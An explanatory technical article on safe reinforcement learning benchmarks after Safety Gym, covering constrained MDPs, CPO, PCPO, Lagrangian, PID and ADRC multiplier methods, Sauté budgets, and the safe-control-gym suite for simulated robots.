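# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks after Safety Gym: Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe, safe-control-gym and driving suites

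## Constrained reinforcement learning and the first Safety Gym, 2017 to 2021

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping a separately counted harm, such as collisions, below a set limit. Researchers compare its algorithms on simulated tasks, mostly with small robots and cars, so that crashes don't hurt anyone. The first widely used suite of such tasks was Safety Gym, which the AI company OpenAI released in November 2019. From 2021, other groups built successors that added driving, camera images, multiple robots and baselines from control engineering, along with shared libraries of algorithms to run on them.

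In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the work described here, the policy is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions. Training is divided into episodes, which have a limited length and end with the simulator resetting the scene. The algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the suite, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training and could hit workers nearby.

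### Reward, cost and the limit

The standard formal statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At every step t the environment returns a reward r_t and, separately, a cost c_t, which is above zero when the agent does something that counts as unsafe. For a policy π, let J_R(π) be the expected total reward over an episode and J_C(π) the expected total cost. The problem is then:

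maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the cost limit. A designer who cares about several kinds of harm can define several cost functions, each with its own limit. Some papers, including *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), write both totals with a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The Safety Gym experiments used undiscounted totals.

The constraint applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs a cost of 50 in half its episodes and none in the other half meets a limit of 25. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, lists several stricter versions: a separate constraint for every state, a cap on the probability that total cost passes some threshold, and a cap on the expected cost of the worst fraction of episodes. Its experiments used the average.

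An older and simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe act and train as usual. Its weakness is that nobody knows the right penalty beforehand. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot ran for reward and accumulated very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. A useful penalty, if one existed, lay in the narrow range between 1 and 5 and could be found only by training again.

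OpenAI illustrated the choice between a fixed penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed, high enough pay per trip makes reckless driving worthwhile. With a constraint, the designer chooses the acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty does not ensure safe behaviour during training, even if it yields a safe policy by the end. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A constraint can express this point directly as a limit on cost.

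Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it makes the agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward would. They see constrained reinforcement learning as moving the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost function without solving it. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that a learned rule against striking people would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward for assembling a particular product. That may well be right, but they did not test it, and all the costs in Safety Gym are hand-written.

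### What Safety Gym contained

Safety Gym consisted of a tool for building environments and a fixed suite of ready-made ones. It ran on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and offered three robots. Point moves in a plane with one actuator for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, so even going straight requires coordinating them. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and must first learn to walk.

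Each robot has three possible tasks. In Goal, it moves to a marked spot, and then a new spot appears. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it pushes a box to a target. The agent also receives small rewards for progress, such as getting nearer to the goal. It perceives the scene through ordinary robot sensors and a simulated lidar, and each lidar sensor detects only one kind of object.

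The unsafe elements are of five kinds: hazards (circles on the ground that the robot can enter but should not), vases (light objects that it should not touch or move), pillars (fixed obstacles), gremlins (moving objects) and, in the Button task, the wrong buttons. Level 0 of each task contains none of them and carries no cost. The other two levels differ in density and in what incurs cost:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
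|---|---|---|
| Goal | hazards; one vase, free to hit | more hazards, and vases |
| Button | hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | more hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | hazards; one pillar, free to hit | more hazards, and pillars |

Three robots, three tasks and two levels make eighteen constrained environments, and another nine at level 0 are for debugging. Names such as PointGoal1 combine robot, task and level. The layout changes at random with every episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe route.

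By default, the suite assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which the robot is doing anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, regardless of how many things it is touching. Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps and set the cost limit at 25 per episode, which allows an unsafe interaction in 2.5% of steps on average. The suite's designers left the choice of limit to the user, and 25 became customary but not universal. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes later experiments with limits of 25 on PointGoal1, 50 on CarButton1 and 200 on DoggoButton1. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the limit to 0. Scores obtained under different limits are not directly comparable, even on the same task, because the limit is part of the problem being solved.

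Ray and colleagues recommended reporting average reward per episode, average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. The cost rate reflects harm done while learning, which the final policy's score leaves out. They acknowledge that a run with widely fluctuating cost can have the same rate as a steady one. They proposed ranking any agent that exceeds the cost limit below any agent that meets it, regardless of reward. Between two agents that meet the limit, one ranks higher if it is better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other.

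### The 2019 ranking

The experiments compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO, two standard methods for training neural-network policies, ignore cost and served as unconstrained baselines. Their Lagrangian versions, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, subtract a weighted cost from the reward and increase the weight while the agent is over the cost limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from the 2017 paper of that name, computes each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit.

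The table shows Ray and colleagues' results at the end of training, averaged over all eighteen constrained environments and three seeds (a seed fixes the random choices of one training run). They scaled every figure so that PPO scores 1. "Violation" is the amount by which cost exceeded the limit, as a fraction of PPO's excess. It is zero for any run that stayed within the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
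|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The two Lagrangian methods, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, rank first by the rule above because only they kept close to the limit. CPO earned more than twice their reward but ranks below them because it removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost. Averaged over all environments, TRPO-Lag earned more reward and PPO-Lag had a slightly lower cost rate, so neither is strictly better. On the six Point environments alone, TRPO-Lag had both the lower cost rate and the higher reward, at 0.565 of PPO's reward compared with 0.348 for PPO-Lag.

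Staying within the limit greatly reduced reward, and with Doggo, the harder robot, it eliminated nearly all of it. PPO-Lag earned 0.0 of PPO's reward with Doggo, and TRPO-Lag earned 0.054. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk and reach goals with Doggo, so the difficulty lay in learning to walk while staying within the limit. CPO on Doggo exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did.

CPO's result was surprising because it contradicted the 2017 paper, and Joshua Achiam co-wrote both. *Constrained Policy Optimization* had compared CPO with a Lagrangian method on five combinations of robot and task. CPO held its cost close to the limit throughout training, while the Lagrangian method repeatedly overshot or overcorrected. The Lagrangian method usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training, however, so its good final scores in 2019 are less surprising than CPO's failure, which needs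 explaining.

Achiam attributes CPO's failure to stay within the cost limit in Safety Gym to approximation error. CPO cannot measure the cost of a policy it has not yet run, so it constrains an estimate, and in Safety Gym the estimate stayed within the limit while the true cost did not. He infers that the new environments were harder than the old ones. But the Safety Gym version of CPO also left out a learned predictor of imminent failure, which had made the constraint stricter in the 2017 version. In the 2017 tests, that predictor made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, although CPO came close to the limit without it too. Ray and colleagues also tuned each algorithm's settings by hand and warned that their results did not represent the best each could do. The ranking is therefore firm evidence about how these five implementations perform on these tasks, but weaker evidence about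 the algorithms in general.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that cost under Lagrangian methods oscillates and overshoots the limit during training. They proposed a more responsive way to set the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight of the penalty on cost, and reported the best results on Safety Gym up to that time. Later suites nonetheless tested the 2019 ranking, which placed Lagrangian methods above CPO.

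### Normalised reward and normalised cost

Many later comparisons use two simpler measures. Normalised reward is an algorithm's reward divided by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task. Normalised cost is the algorithm's cost divided by the cost limit, so a value above 1 means the algorithm exceeded the limit.

For example, Ji and colleagues report a normalised cost of 1.93 for PPO on their version of PointGoal1. With the limit at 25, that is about 48 unsafe steps per episode. TRPO-Lag earned 72% of PPO's reward with a normalised cost of 0.91, or about 23 unsafe steps, which is within the limit. CPO earned 78% of PPO's reward, but its normalised cost of 1.10, or 27.5 unsafe steps, exceeded the limit, so it ranks below TRPO-Lag under the 2019 rule.

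These costs are on a different scale from the violations in the 2019 table. CPO's excess here is 2.5 and PPO's is 23.25. The 2019 formula would therefore give CPO a violation of about 0.11, while the newer formula gives 1.10. A score of 0.593 is a serious breach on the old scale but well within the limit on the new one. The old scale has an advantage when averaging over tasks, because runs inside the limit count as zero and cannot offset breaches elsewhere. With normalised cost, 0.5 on one task and 1.5 on another average to 1.0, which appears acceptable despite the breach.

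Normalised reward also needs to be interpreted with care because it depends on how well PPO trained. Ji and colleagues report a normalised reward of 2.22 for CPO on PointPush1, more than double that of PPO, which is free to ignore cost. PPO most likely did badly on that task.

### Why other groups replaced it

Complaints about Safety Gym mainly concerned its software. The suite reached MuJoCo through mujoco-py, a Python interface. Ji and colleagues write that its maintainers stopped supporting it after 2021. Installation was cumbersome and depended on specific versions of the GCC compiler. The suite had only three robots and three main tasks. Its scenes consisted of basic geometric shapes, which made it a poor test for agents that see through a camera, and rendering was slow on servers without a display. Ji and colleagues had reason to emphasize these faults because they were presenting a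 replacement, Safety-Gymnasium, though they also credited Safety Gym with inspiring their work.

A separate group had already made similar complaints about the algorithm code that accompanied the suite. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which introduced a toolkit for autonomous driving, objected that the code used a deprecated version of TensorFlow, that its modules were too entangled to extend, and that it included only older algorithms. Those algorithms also needed tens of millions of simulated steps. In the 2019 experiments, each run took 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo.

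The Safety Gym tasks were still hard when the software became outdated. As late as 2023, *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* chose the Push tasks because earlier methods either hit obstacles or got stuck before finishing. Safety-Gymnasium therefore kept the three robots and the Goal, Button and Push tasks, and added to them.

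## How the compared algorithms hold cost under a limit

CPO and the related PCPO predict the next policy's cost before running it and restrict the update to keep that cost under the limit. Lagrangian methods measure the cost after running the policy and adjust a penalty on it. State augmentation, the newest of these approaches, adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's state, so the agent can become more careful as the allowance shrinks.

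Most of these algorithms use advantages to update the policy. The reward advantage A_R(s, a) is how much more total reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s than from following its current policy there. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. Neural networks trained alongside the policy estimate both. A good update makes actions with high A_R more likely and actions with high A_C less likely.

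### CPO: predict the cost, then restrict the step

CPO extends TRPO, which improves a policy in small steps. TRPO looks for the policy with the highest expected advantage within a distance δ of the current one. The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the agent visits. The policies within that distance form the trust region. CPO adds a condition on cost. With π_k as the current policy, π as the new one and γ as the discount factor, the problem is:

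maximise E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The left side of the cost condition is a prediction: the current policy's cost plus the expected change.

Solving this exactly is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO solves a simplified version. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of reward, b the gradient of cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the current excess over the limit. H is a matrix that describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. CPO treats reward and cost as straight lines and the KL divergence as a quadratic:

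maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The solution points in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν is the weight on cost. CPO computes ν from scratch at every update, making it just large enough for the predicted cost to meet the limit. A line search then shortens the step, if necessary, until the sampled estimates satisfy the original conditions.

Sometimes no step works. The largest predicted cost reduction inside the trust region is √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b), and if the excess c is larger than that, every allowed step still leaves the predicted cost above the limit. Suppose the policy costs 40 with a limit of 25, and the largest possible reduction is 6. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest:

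x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

If the predictions hold and the largest reduction stays at 6, two such recovery steps bring the cost to 28. An ordinary update can then remove the remaining excess of 3.

The prediction can be wrong because it averages over situations that the old policy visited, and a new policy may visit different ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO's estimates as first-order approximations, which match the true reward and cost in value and slope at the current policy but may not match further away. The straight-line simplification and the limited number of episodes add more error. The line search can't detect the sampling error because it checks the same samples.

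*Constrained Policy Optimization* proves a bound on the damage from a single update that solves the unsimplified problem:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows a cost of about d + 1,400·ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_C is below about 0.07. The same paper derives an update that provably stays within the limit, but its steps are very small when γ is close to 1. CPO drops that guarantee to allow larger steps.

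CPO leaves no margin for predicting too low a cost, so it tends to settle above the limit, as it did in Safety Gym. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, found the same tendency in CPO-type methods generally. They keep reward near the unconstrained level but fail to stay safe on high-dimensional tasks.

### PCPO: improve first, correct afterwards

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split CPO's problem in two. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes a plain TRPO step that ignores cost. It then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. In the notation above:

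reward step: y = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g

projection: x = y − max(0, (c + bᵀy) / (bᵀL⁻¹b)) · L⁻¹b

The matrix L defines "nearest" by KL divergence when it is set to H, and by distance between the parameters when it is set to the identity matrix. The expression c + bᵀy is the predicted excess over the limit after the reward step. If a policy has a cost of 20 and the limit is 25, a reward step that adds 3 gives a predicted cost of 23, and the projection does nothing. If the reward step adds 9, the predicted excess is 4, and the projection moves the policy just far enough to remove it.

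PCPO uses the same formula whether or not the current policy is within the limit, so it needs neither a recovery rule nor a line search. However, the trust region restricts only the reward step. When the policy is far over the limit, the projection can move it a long way using a cost estimate that is accurate only near the current policy. Yang and colleagues' bound on the overshoot accounts for this. It equals CPO's bound for a policy within the limit, but replaces δ with δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b) for a policy over the limit. In the earlier example, with an excess of 15 and a largest trust-region reduction of 6, δ becomes 7.25δ, which makes the worst-case overshoot about 2.7 times as large for the same ε_C.

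Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four tasks, none of them from Safety Gym: two simulated-robot tasks from the 2017 CPO paper and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints. They reported 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods.

### Lagrangian methods: put a price on cost

PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by charging for cost:

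maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The price λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a given λ, the policy update is an ordinary PPO or TRPO step with A_R − λA_C in place of A_R. Some implementations also divide by 1 + λ, so that a high price changes the direction of the update without making it enormous. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and adjusts the price by a step size η:

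λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

With a cost limit of 25, a step size of 0.01 and a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero, five successive batches with average costs of 60, 50, 35, 20 and 10 produce multipliers of 0.35, 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50. The multiplier is higher after the fifth batch than after the first, even though average cost has fallen from 60 to 10, well below the limit. If cost stays at 10, the multiplier takes four more updates to reach zero.

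The penalty on cost starts rising only once cost has crossed the limit of 25, and by then the policy may have learned a fast but unsafe route. While the penalty remains too high, the agent gives up reward by being more cautious than the limit requires. As the penalty falls, riskier behaviour becomes worthwhile again and cost climbs. The typical failure is therefore oscillation between violating the limit and being too cautious.

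*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2005 proof by Vivek Borkar that the Lagrange multiplier converges to its optimal value if the policy settles much faster than the multiplier changes. In practice, the policy and the multiplier change together. A smaller η slows the multiplier, which comes closer to the proof's condition but leaves the agent over the limit for longer at the start. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* attributes the instability instead to the non-convex shape of the objective, which better timing of the multiplier's updates would not change.

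The simple rule for updating the Lagrange multiplier also varies between programs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), for example, uses Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. With Adam, a steady excess of 35 over the cost limit raises the multiplier about as fast as a steady excess of 5, whereas the plain rule raises it seven times as fast.

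### PID control of the multiplier

Control engineers recognise the Lagrangian update as integral control: the price is a running sum of past excesses. Industrial controllers usually add a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and often a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues did the same for the multiplier. With e = J_C − d as the latest excess, the PID rule is:

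λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·D)

I is the running sum of excesses, kept at zero or above. D is the latest rise in cost, and counts as zero if cost fell. The three constants, or gains, weight the terms. With K_I = 0.01 the integral term reproduces the example above, and a proportional gain of 0.01 changes the price as follows:

| Measured cost | Excess over 25 | Price, integral only | Price, integral and proportional |
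|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 35 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 10 | −15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The Lagrange multiplier now rises sooner, peaks one update earlier and ends lower. The derivative term adds nothing here because cost falls throughout. If cost then rose from 10 to 22, a derivative gain of 0.01 would add 0.12 to the multiplier while the agent was still under the limit.

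Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar method from optimisation theory. Their constraints apply to each state separately, so a neural network assigns each state its own multiplier, λ. They also penalise the square of the violation, which makes the effective multiplier λ plus a constant times the current violation. Like the proportional term, this addition responds immediately, while λ takes time to catch up.

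PID control adds gains that the user has to choose, and the evidence for it is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported clear improvements, but *Saute RL* (2022), which compared several methods on its own versions of the tasks, found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lag, even after considerable tuning.

### First-order and penalty methods

CPO and PCPO have to solve equations involving H, which is expensive for large networks. Several later algorithms use only gradients, as PPO does.

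FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space, 2020) begins with the same trust-region problem as CPO but solves it for action probabilities instead of network parameters. In that form the answer has a formula:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp((A_R(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / τ)

The target policy π* raises or lowers each action's old probability according to the action's reward advantage minus ν times its cost advantage, and the constant τ controls how sharply. The network usually can't represent π* exactly, so FOCOPS trains it by gradient descent to approximate π*. FOCOPS adjusts ν gradually from measured cost, as a Lagrangian method does, so ν can lag in the same way.

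CUP (Constrained Update Projection, 2022) keeps PCPO's two stages, first improving reward and then looking for a policy close to the improved one but with lower predicted cost. Both stages use gradient steps, and a multiplier in the second stage sets the weight on cost. The multiplier again follows measured cost, so CUP also corrects some errors only after they happen.

P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, 2022) does without a changing price. Its objective is, in simplified form:

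maximise PPO objective − κ · max(0, predicted cost − d)

Unlike the fixed penalty that Safety Gym's designers criticised, this penalty is zero when the predicted cost is within the limit. If the limit is 25, a predicted cost of 20 incurs no penalty, and a predicted cost of 30 incurs a penalty of 5κ. In theory, a finite κ gives this problem the same solution as the constrained one, as long as κ is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier. But nobody knows that multiplier in advance. If κ is too small, the agent still gains more reward by violating the limit than it loses to the penalty. If κ is much too large, the updates swing abruptly between ignoring cost and doing little except reducing it, depending on which side of the limit the estimate falls.

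### Showing the agent its remaining budget

The algorithms so far constrain the average over episodes, and the agent doesn't know how much cost it has already incurred. Sauté, from 2022, gives it that information. It adds a number z to the observation, which starts at the cost limit and falls by the cost of each step:

z_0 = d, z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

With discounting, the formula also rescales z, the remaining cost budget, at every step. The agent earns its normal reward while z is zero or above and receives a large fixed penalty when z is below zero. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no separate constraint, so PPO or TRPO can train on it directly. The agent can learn to cut across the edge of a hazard when it has 20 of its 25 cost units left, and to go around when it has only one. Sauté's goal is stricter than the CMDP's because it seeks to keep every episode within the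 limit.

The authors' training results on a task with the Car robot illustrate the difference. Each column gives the cost per episode, and one in ten or one in a hundred episodes cost at least as much as the last two columns show:

| Algorithm | Mean | Worst 10% begin at | Worst 1% begin at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lag | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
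| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the two Lagrangian methods had a mean cost well below 25, but a tenth of their episodes had a cost of about twice that or more, which a constraint on the average permits. Under Sauté, at least 99% of episodes had no cost. Its mean of 0.22 implies that the few remaining episodes had an average cost of at least 22.

Under the penalty scheme, every step after the budget is used up earns the same penalty, whether the agent has one more collision or twenty. A tight budget can also make the task hard to learn. Simmer, also from 2022, addresses safety during training by changing the budget over time, for example by starting with a small budget and raising it as the agent learns. One version sets the budget with a feedback controller, which again requires choosing how fast to adjust it.

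### How much the multiplier matters

Spoor and colleagues asked how much a Lagrangian method's results depend on the multiplier λ. They trained PPO with λ fixed at each of 25 values from 0.1 to 10 and recorded the final reward and cost. They used these curves to find λ*, the fixed value at which cost should just meet the limit. They compared λ* with the plain Lagrangian update and with PID control.

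The first version of the study covered four navigation tasks with the Point robot, and a 2026 revision added four velocity tasks, in which a simulated robot must run without exceeding a set speed. The full experiment took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each, with ten seeds per setting. Spoor and colleagues also rescaled the gradients so that reward and cost influence the policy equally at λ = 1 on every task. Differences in λ* are therefore not just due to the units used for each task's reward.

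| Task | λ* at limit 25 | λ* at a second limit |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| PointGoal1 | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| PointButton1 | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| PointPush1 | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Hopper velocity | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d velocity | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant velocity | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

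At the usual cost limit of 25, the best multiplier on cost for PointButton1 is almost six times that for PointPush1. Difficulty doesn't explain the differences, since Spoor and colleagues consider Push the most complex of the four navigation tasks, yet it needs the lowest multiplier. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 roughly doubles the best multiplier for Goal and Button and triples it for Push. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar spread for agents that adapt to new tasks without further training. The largest fixed multiplier that preserved at least 75% of reward was 1 on one task, 10 on two others and 30 on the remaining two.

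These results favour automatic adjustment, as did the original four-task comparison, where the plain update matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and beat it on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the path of training. An adjustable multiplier can be low while the agent is learning to move and high once it is earning reward, which is impossible with a fixed multiplier.

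The methods did less well in the eight-task comparison, where none was consistently best and the best one sometimes changed when only the limit did. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three had an average cost above the limit. Even a carefully chosen fixed penalty weight could land far from the target. On PointCircle1, it produced a cost of 4.75 when the target was 25. Results also varied widely between seeds, so a method that meets the limit on average can still exceed it in individual runs.

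In the first version of the study, PID control reduced oscillation but needed careful tuning and did not reliably improve results. The revision tested only one set of gains, with the derivative gain at zero. Its results are good evidence that PID control doesn't work well on every task without tuning, but weak evidence about how it performs when tuned.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at more than one limit, including one where tightening the limit reduces reward a lot and one where it reduces reward only a little. For PointGoal1 they suggest limits of 15 and 40. Their results suggest that a ranking of Lagrangian methods at a limit of 25 may not hold at 15 or 40.

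### A controller with a moving target

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, tried to reduce the tuning by using another controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything it can't model as a single disturbance, estimates it from recent measurements and compensates for it. In safe reinforcement learning, the disturbance includes noise in the measured cost and changes in the policy.

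Their method also replaces the fixed limit with a target r that begins at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d. If cost starts at 60 and is level, the target is:

r(t) = 25 + 35(1 + c_r·t)·e^(−c_r·t)

With c_r = 0.1, the target is about 51 at t = 10 and 26 at t = 50. Zhang and colleagues argue that demanding full compliance at once makes the price jump, which causes the overshoot that the constraint should prevent. The price follows from the gap e = J_C − r, its rate of change e′ and its accumulated total:

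λ = (k_p + ωk_d)·e + (k_d + ω)·e′ + ωk_p·∫e dt − r″

The gains k_p and k_d are set by hand, and ω controls how fast the disturbance estimate adapts. If r is the constant d, this is a PID controller with its three gains tied together by ω. The method therefore adds a moving target and a rule for choosing ω during training, based on how sharply cost has been changing.

Zhang and colleagues attached the controller to PPO and TRPO and to two algorithms that reuse old experience, DDPG and TD3. They ran them in OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, on a Push task with the Car robot and a Goal task with a robot modelled on a racing car. The table shows how often cost exceeded the limit during training, in percent:

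| Task | Base algorithm | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | PPO | 68.5 | 62.4 | 42.2 |
| CarPush | TRPO | 54.9 | 44.8 | 29.1 |
| CarPush | DDPG | 65.5 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| CarPush | TD3 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 40.6 |
| RacecarGoal | PPO | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| RacecarGoal | TRPO | 64.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| RacecarGoal | DDPG | 71.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| RacecarGoal | TD3 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

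ADRC has the lowest rate in every row, but the gain on RacecarGoal with DDPG and TD3 is small. With PPO on the same task, the gain is large but uncertain, because the standard deviations are about 25 points for PID and 22 for ADRC.

The abstract gives larger reductions: up to 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower average cost. In no row above do violations fall by much more than half. The abstract's figures match the reductions relative to PID control in a single setting from a separate test of the gains, PPO on RacecarGoal with k_p = 0.01. The violation rate there was 20.4%, against 79.3% for PID.

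That test also weakens the claim that ADRC removes the need for tuning. The violation rate was 33.1% with k_p at 0.1 and 70.0% with k_p at 1, not far below the rate for PID. Raising c_r, which controls the speed of the moving target, from 0.1 to 0.25 almost doubled the rate for PPO, to 62.8%. Every setting still beat the PID baseline with PPO, but the size of the advantage depended on the setting. Removing the moving target raised the rate from 33.1% to 65.4%, and removing ω raised it to 54.1%.

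An agent can reduce violations simply by doing less, so its reward matters as well as its cost. Zhang and colleagues examined trained policies on a velocity task with a swimming robot. With PPO, ADRC had a lower average cost than PID control, 16.8 against 22.4, and slightly less reward, 29.4 against 30.1. With TRPO, ADRC earned more reward than PID, 36.3 against 28.7, also at a lower cost.

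## safe-control-gym: reinforcement learning against control theory, from 2021

PID control and ADRC are control engineering techniques that reinforcement learning researchers borrowed to set a multiplier. Control engineers also have complete methods for steering a robot within limits, but the Safety Gym experiments included none of them. In 2021, Yuan, Hall and colleagues at the University of Toronto released safe-control-gym, a suite that runs both kinds of method on the same simulated robots under the same constraints. In *safe-control-gym* (2021), they said they built the suite because researchers had no open-source tools for comparing the two fields.

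A control engineer usually designs a controller from equations for how the robot moves, while a reinforcement learning agent usually learns from trials without such equations. OpenAI's Gym, the standard interface between learning code and simulated tasks, suited only reinforcement learning because it gave the algorithm observations and rewards but no equations.

### What the suite adds to Gym

The Toronto group kept Gym's interface, so existing learning code still runs. At every reset, the environment also returns the robot's equations of motion, the formula that scores the task and any constraints, all written in CasADi, a tool for symbolic mathematics. A controller can differentiate these formulas or use them in an optimisation problem. The robot is simulated separately in PyBullet, a physics engine, so an experimenter can give the controller a wrong mass and test how well it still performs.

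Users can also disturb the robot by randomising its starting position, masses and lengths, by adding noise, steps or impulses to its commands and measurements, or by pushing it with forces that imitate wind. A configuration file records all these settings so that another group can repeat the experiment. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) judged that the disturbances and symbolic formulas may make the suite more suitable than Safety Gym for research on moving from simulation to real robots.

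The original suite had three systems. The cart-pole is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it, and the controller pushes the cart sideways to keep the pole upright. The 1D quadrotor is a four-rotor drone that moves only up and down. With z as height, T as total thrust, m as mass and g as gravity, its motion is:

z̈ = T/m − g

The 2D quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has two thrusts, one for each side. With θ as its pitch angle, d as the lever arm of the rotors and I as the moment of inertia:

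ẍ = sin θ · (T₁ + T₂)/m

z̈ = cos θ · (T₁ + T₂)/m − g

θ̈ = (T₂ − T₁) · d/I

The drone has to tilt to move sideways, which reduces its lift. All three systems are unstable, so a controller that does nothing soon fails. The code later gained a full 3D quadrotor.

In the stabilisation task, the robot must reach a fixed state and stay there. In the tracking task, it must follow a moving target along a circle, sine wave, figure eight or square. The score adds up the squared deviations of the state x and the input u from their reference values, with weights Q and R:

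J = ½ Σ (x − x_ref)ᵀQ(x − x_ref) + ½ Σ (u − u_ref)ᵀR(u − u_ref)

J measures how badly the robot does the task. Control engineers call it a cost, but it doesn't measure safety. Learning agents receive −J as their reward.

### A constraint at every step

Safety enters through separate constraint functions, which must satisfy:

c(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0 at every step i

For example, a user writes x − 0.2 ≤ 0 and −x − 0.2 ≤ 0 to keep a cart within 0.2 metres of the centre. This state-wise constraint is much stricter than the cost limit in a CMDP. An agent that spends 25 of 1,000 steps in a hazard meets a cost limit of 25 but violates a state-wise constraint 25 times.

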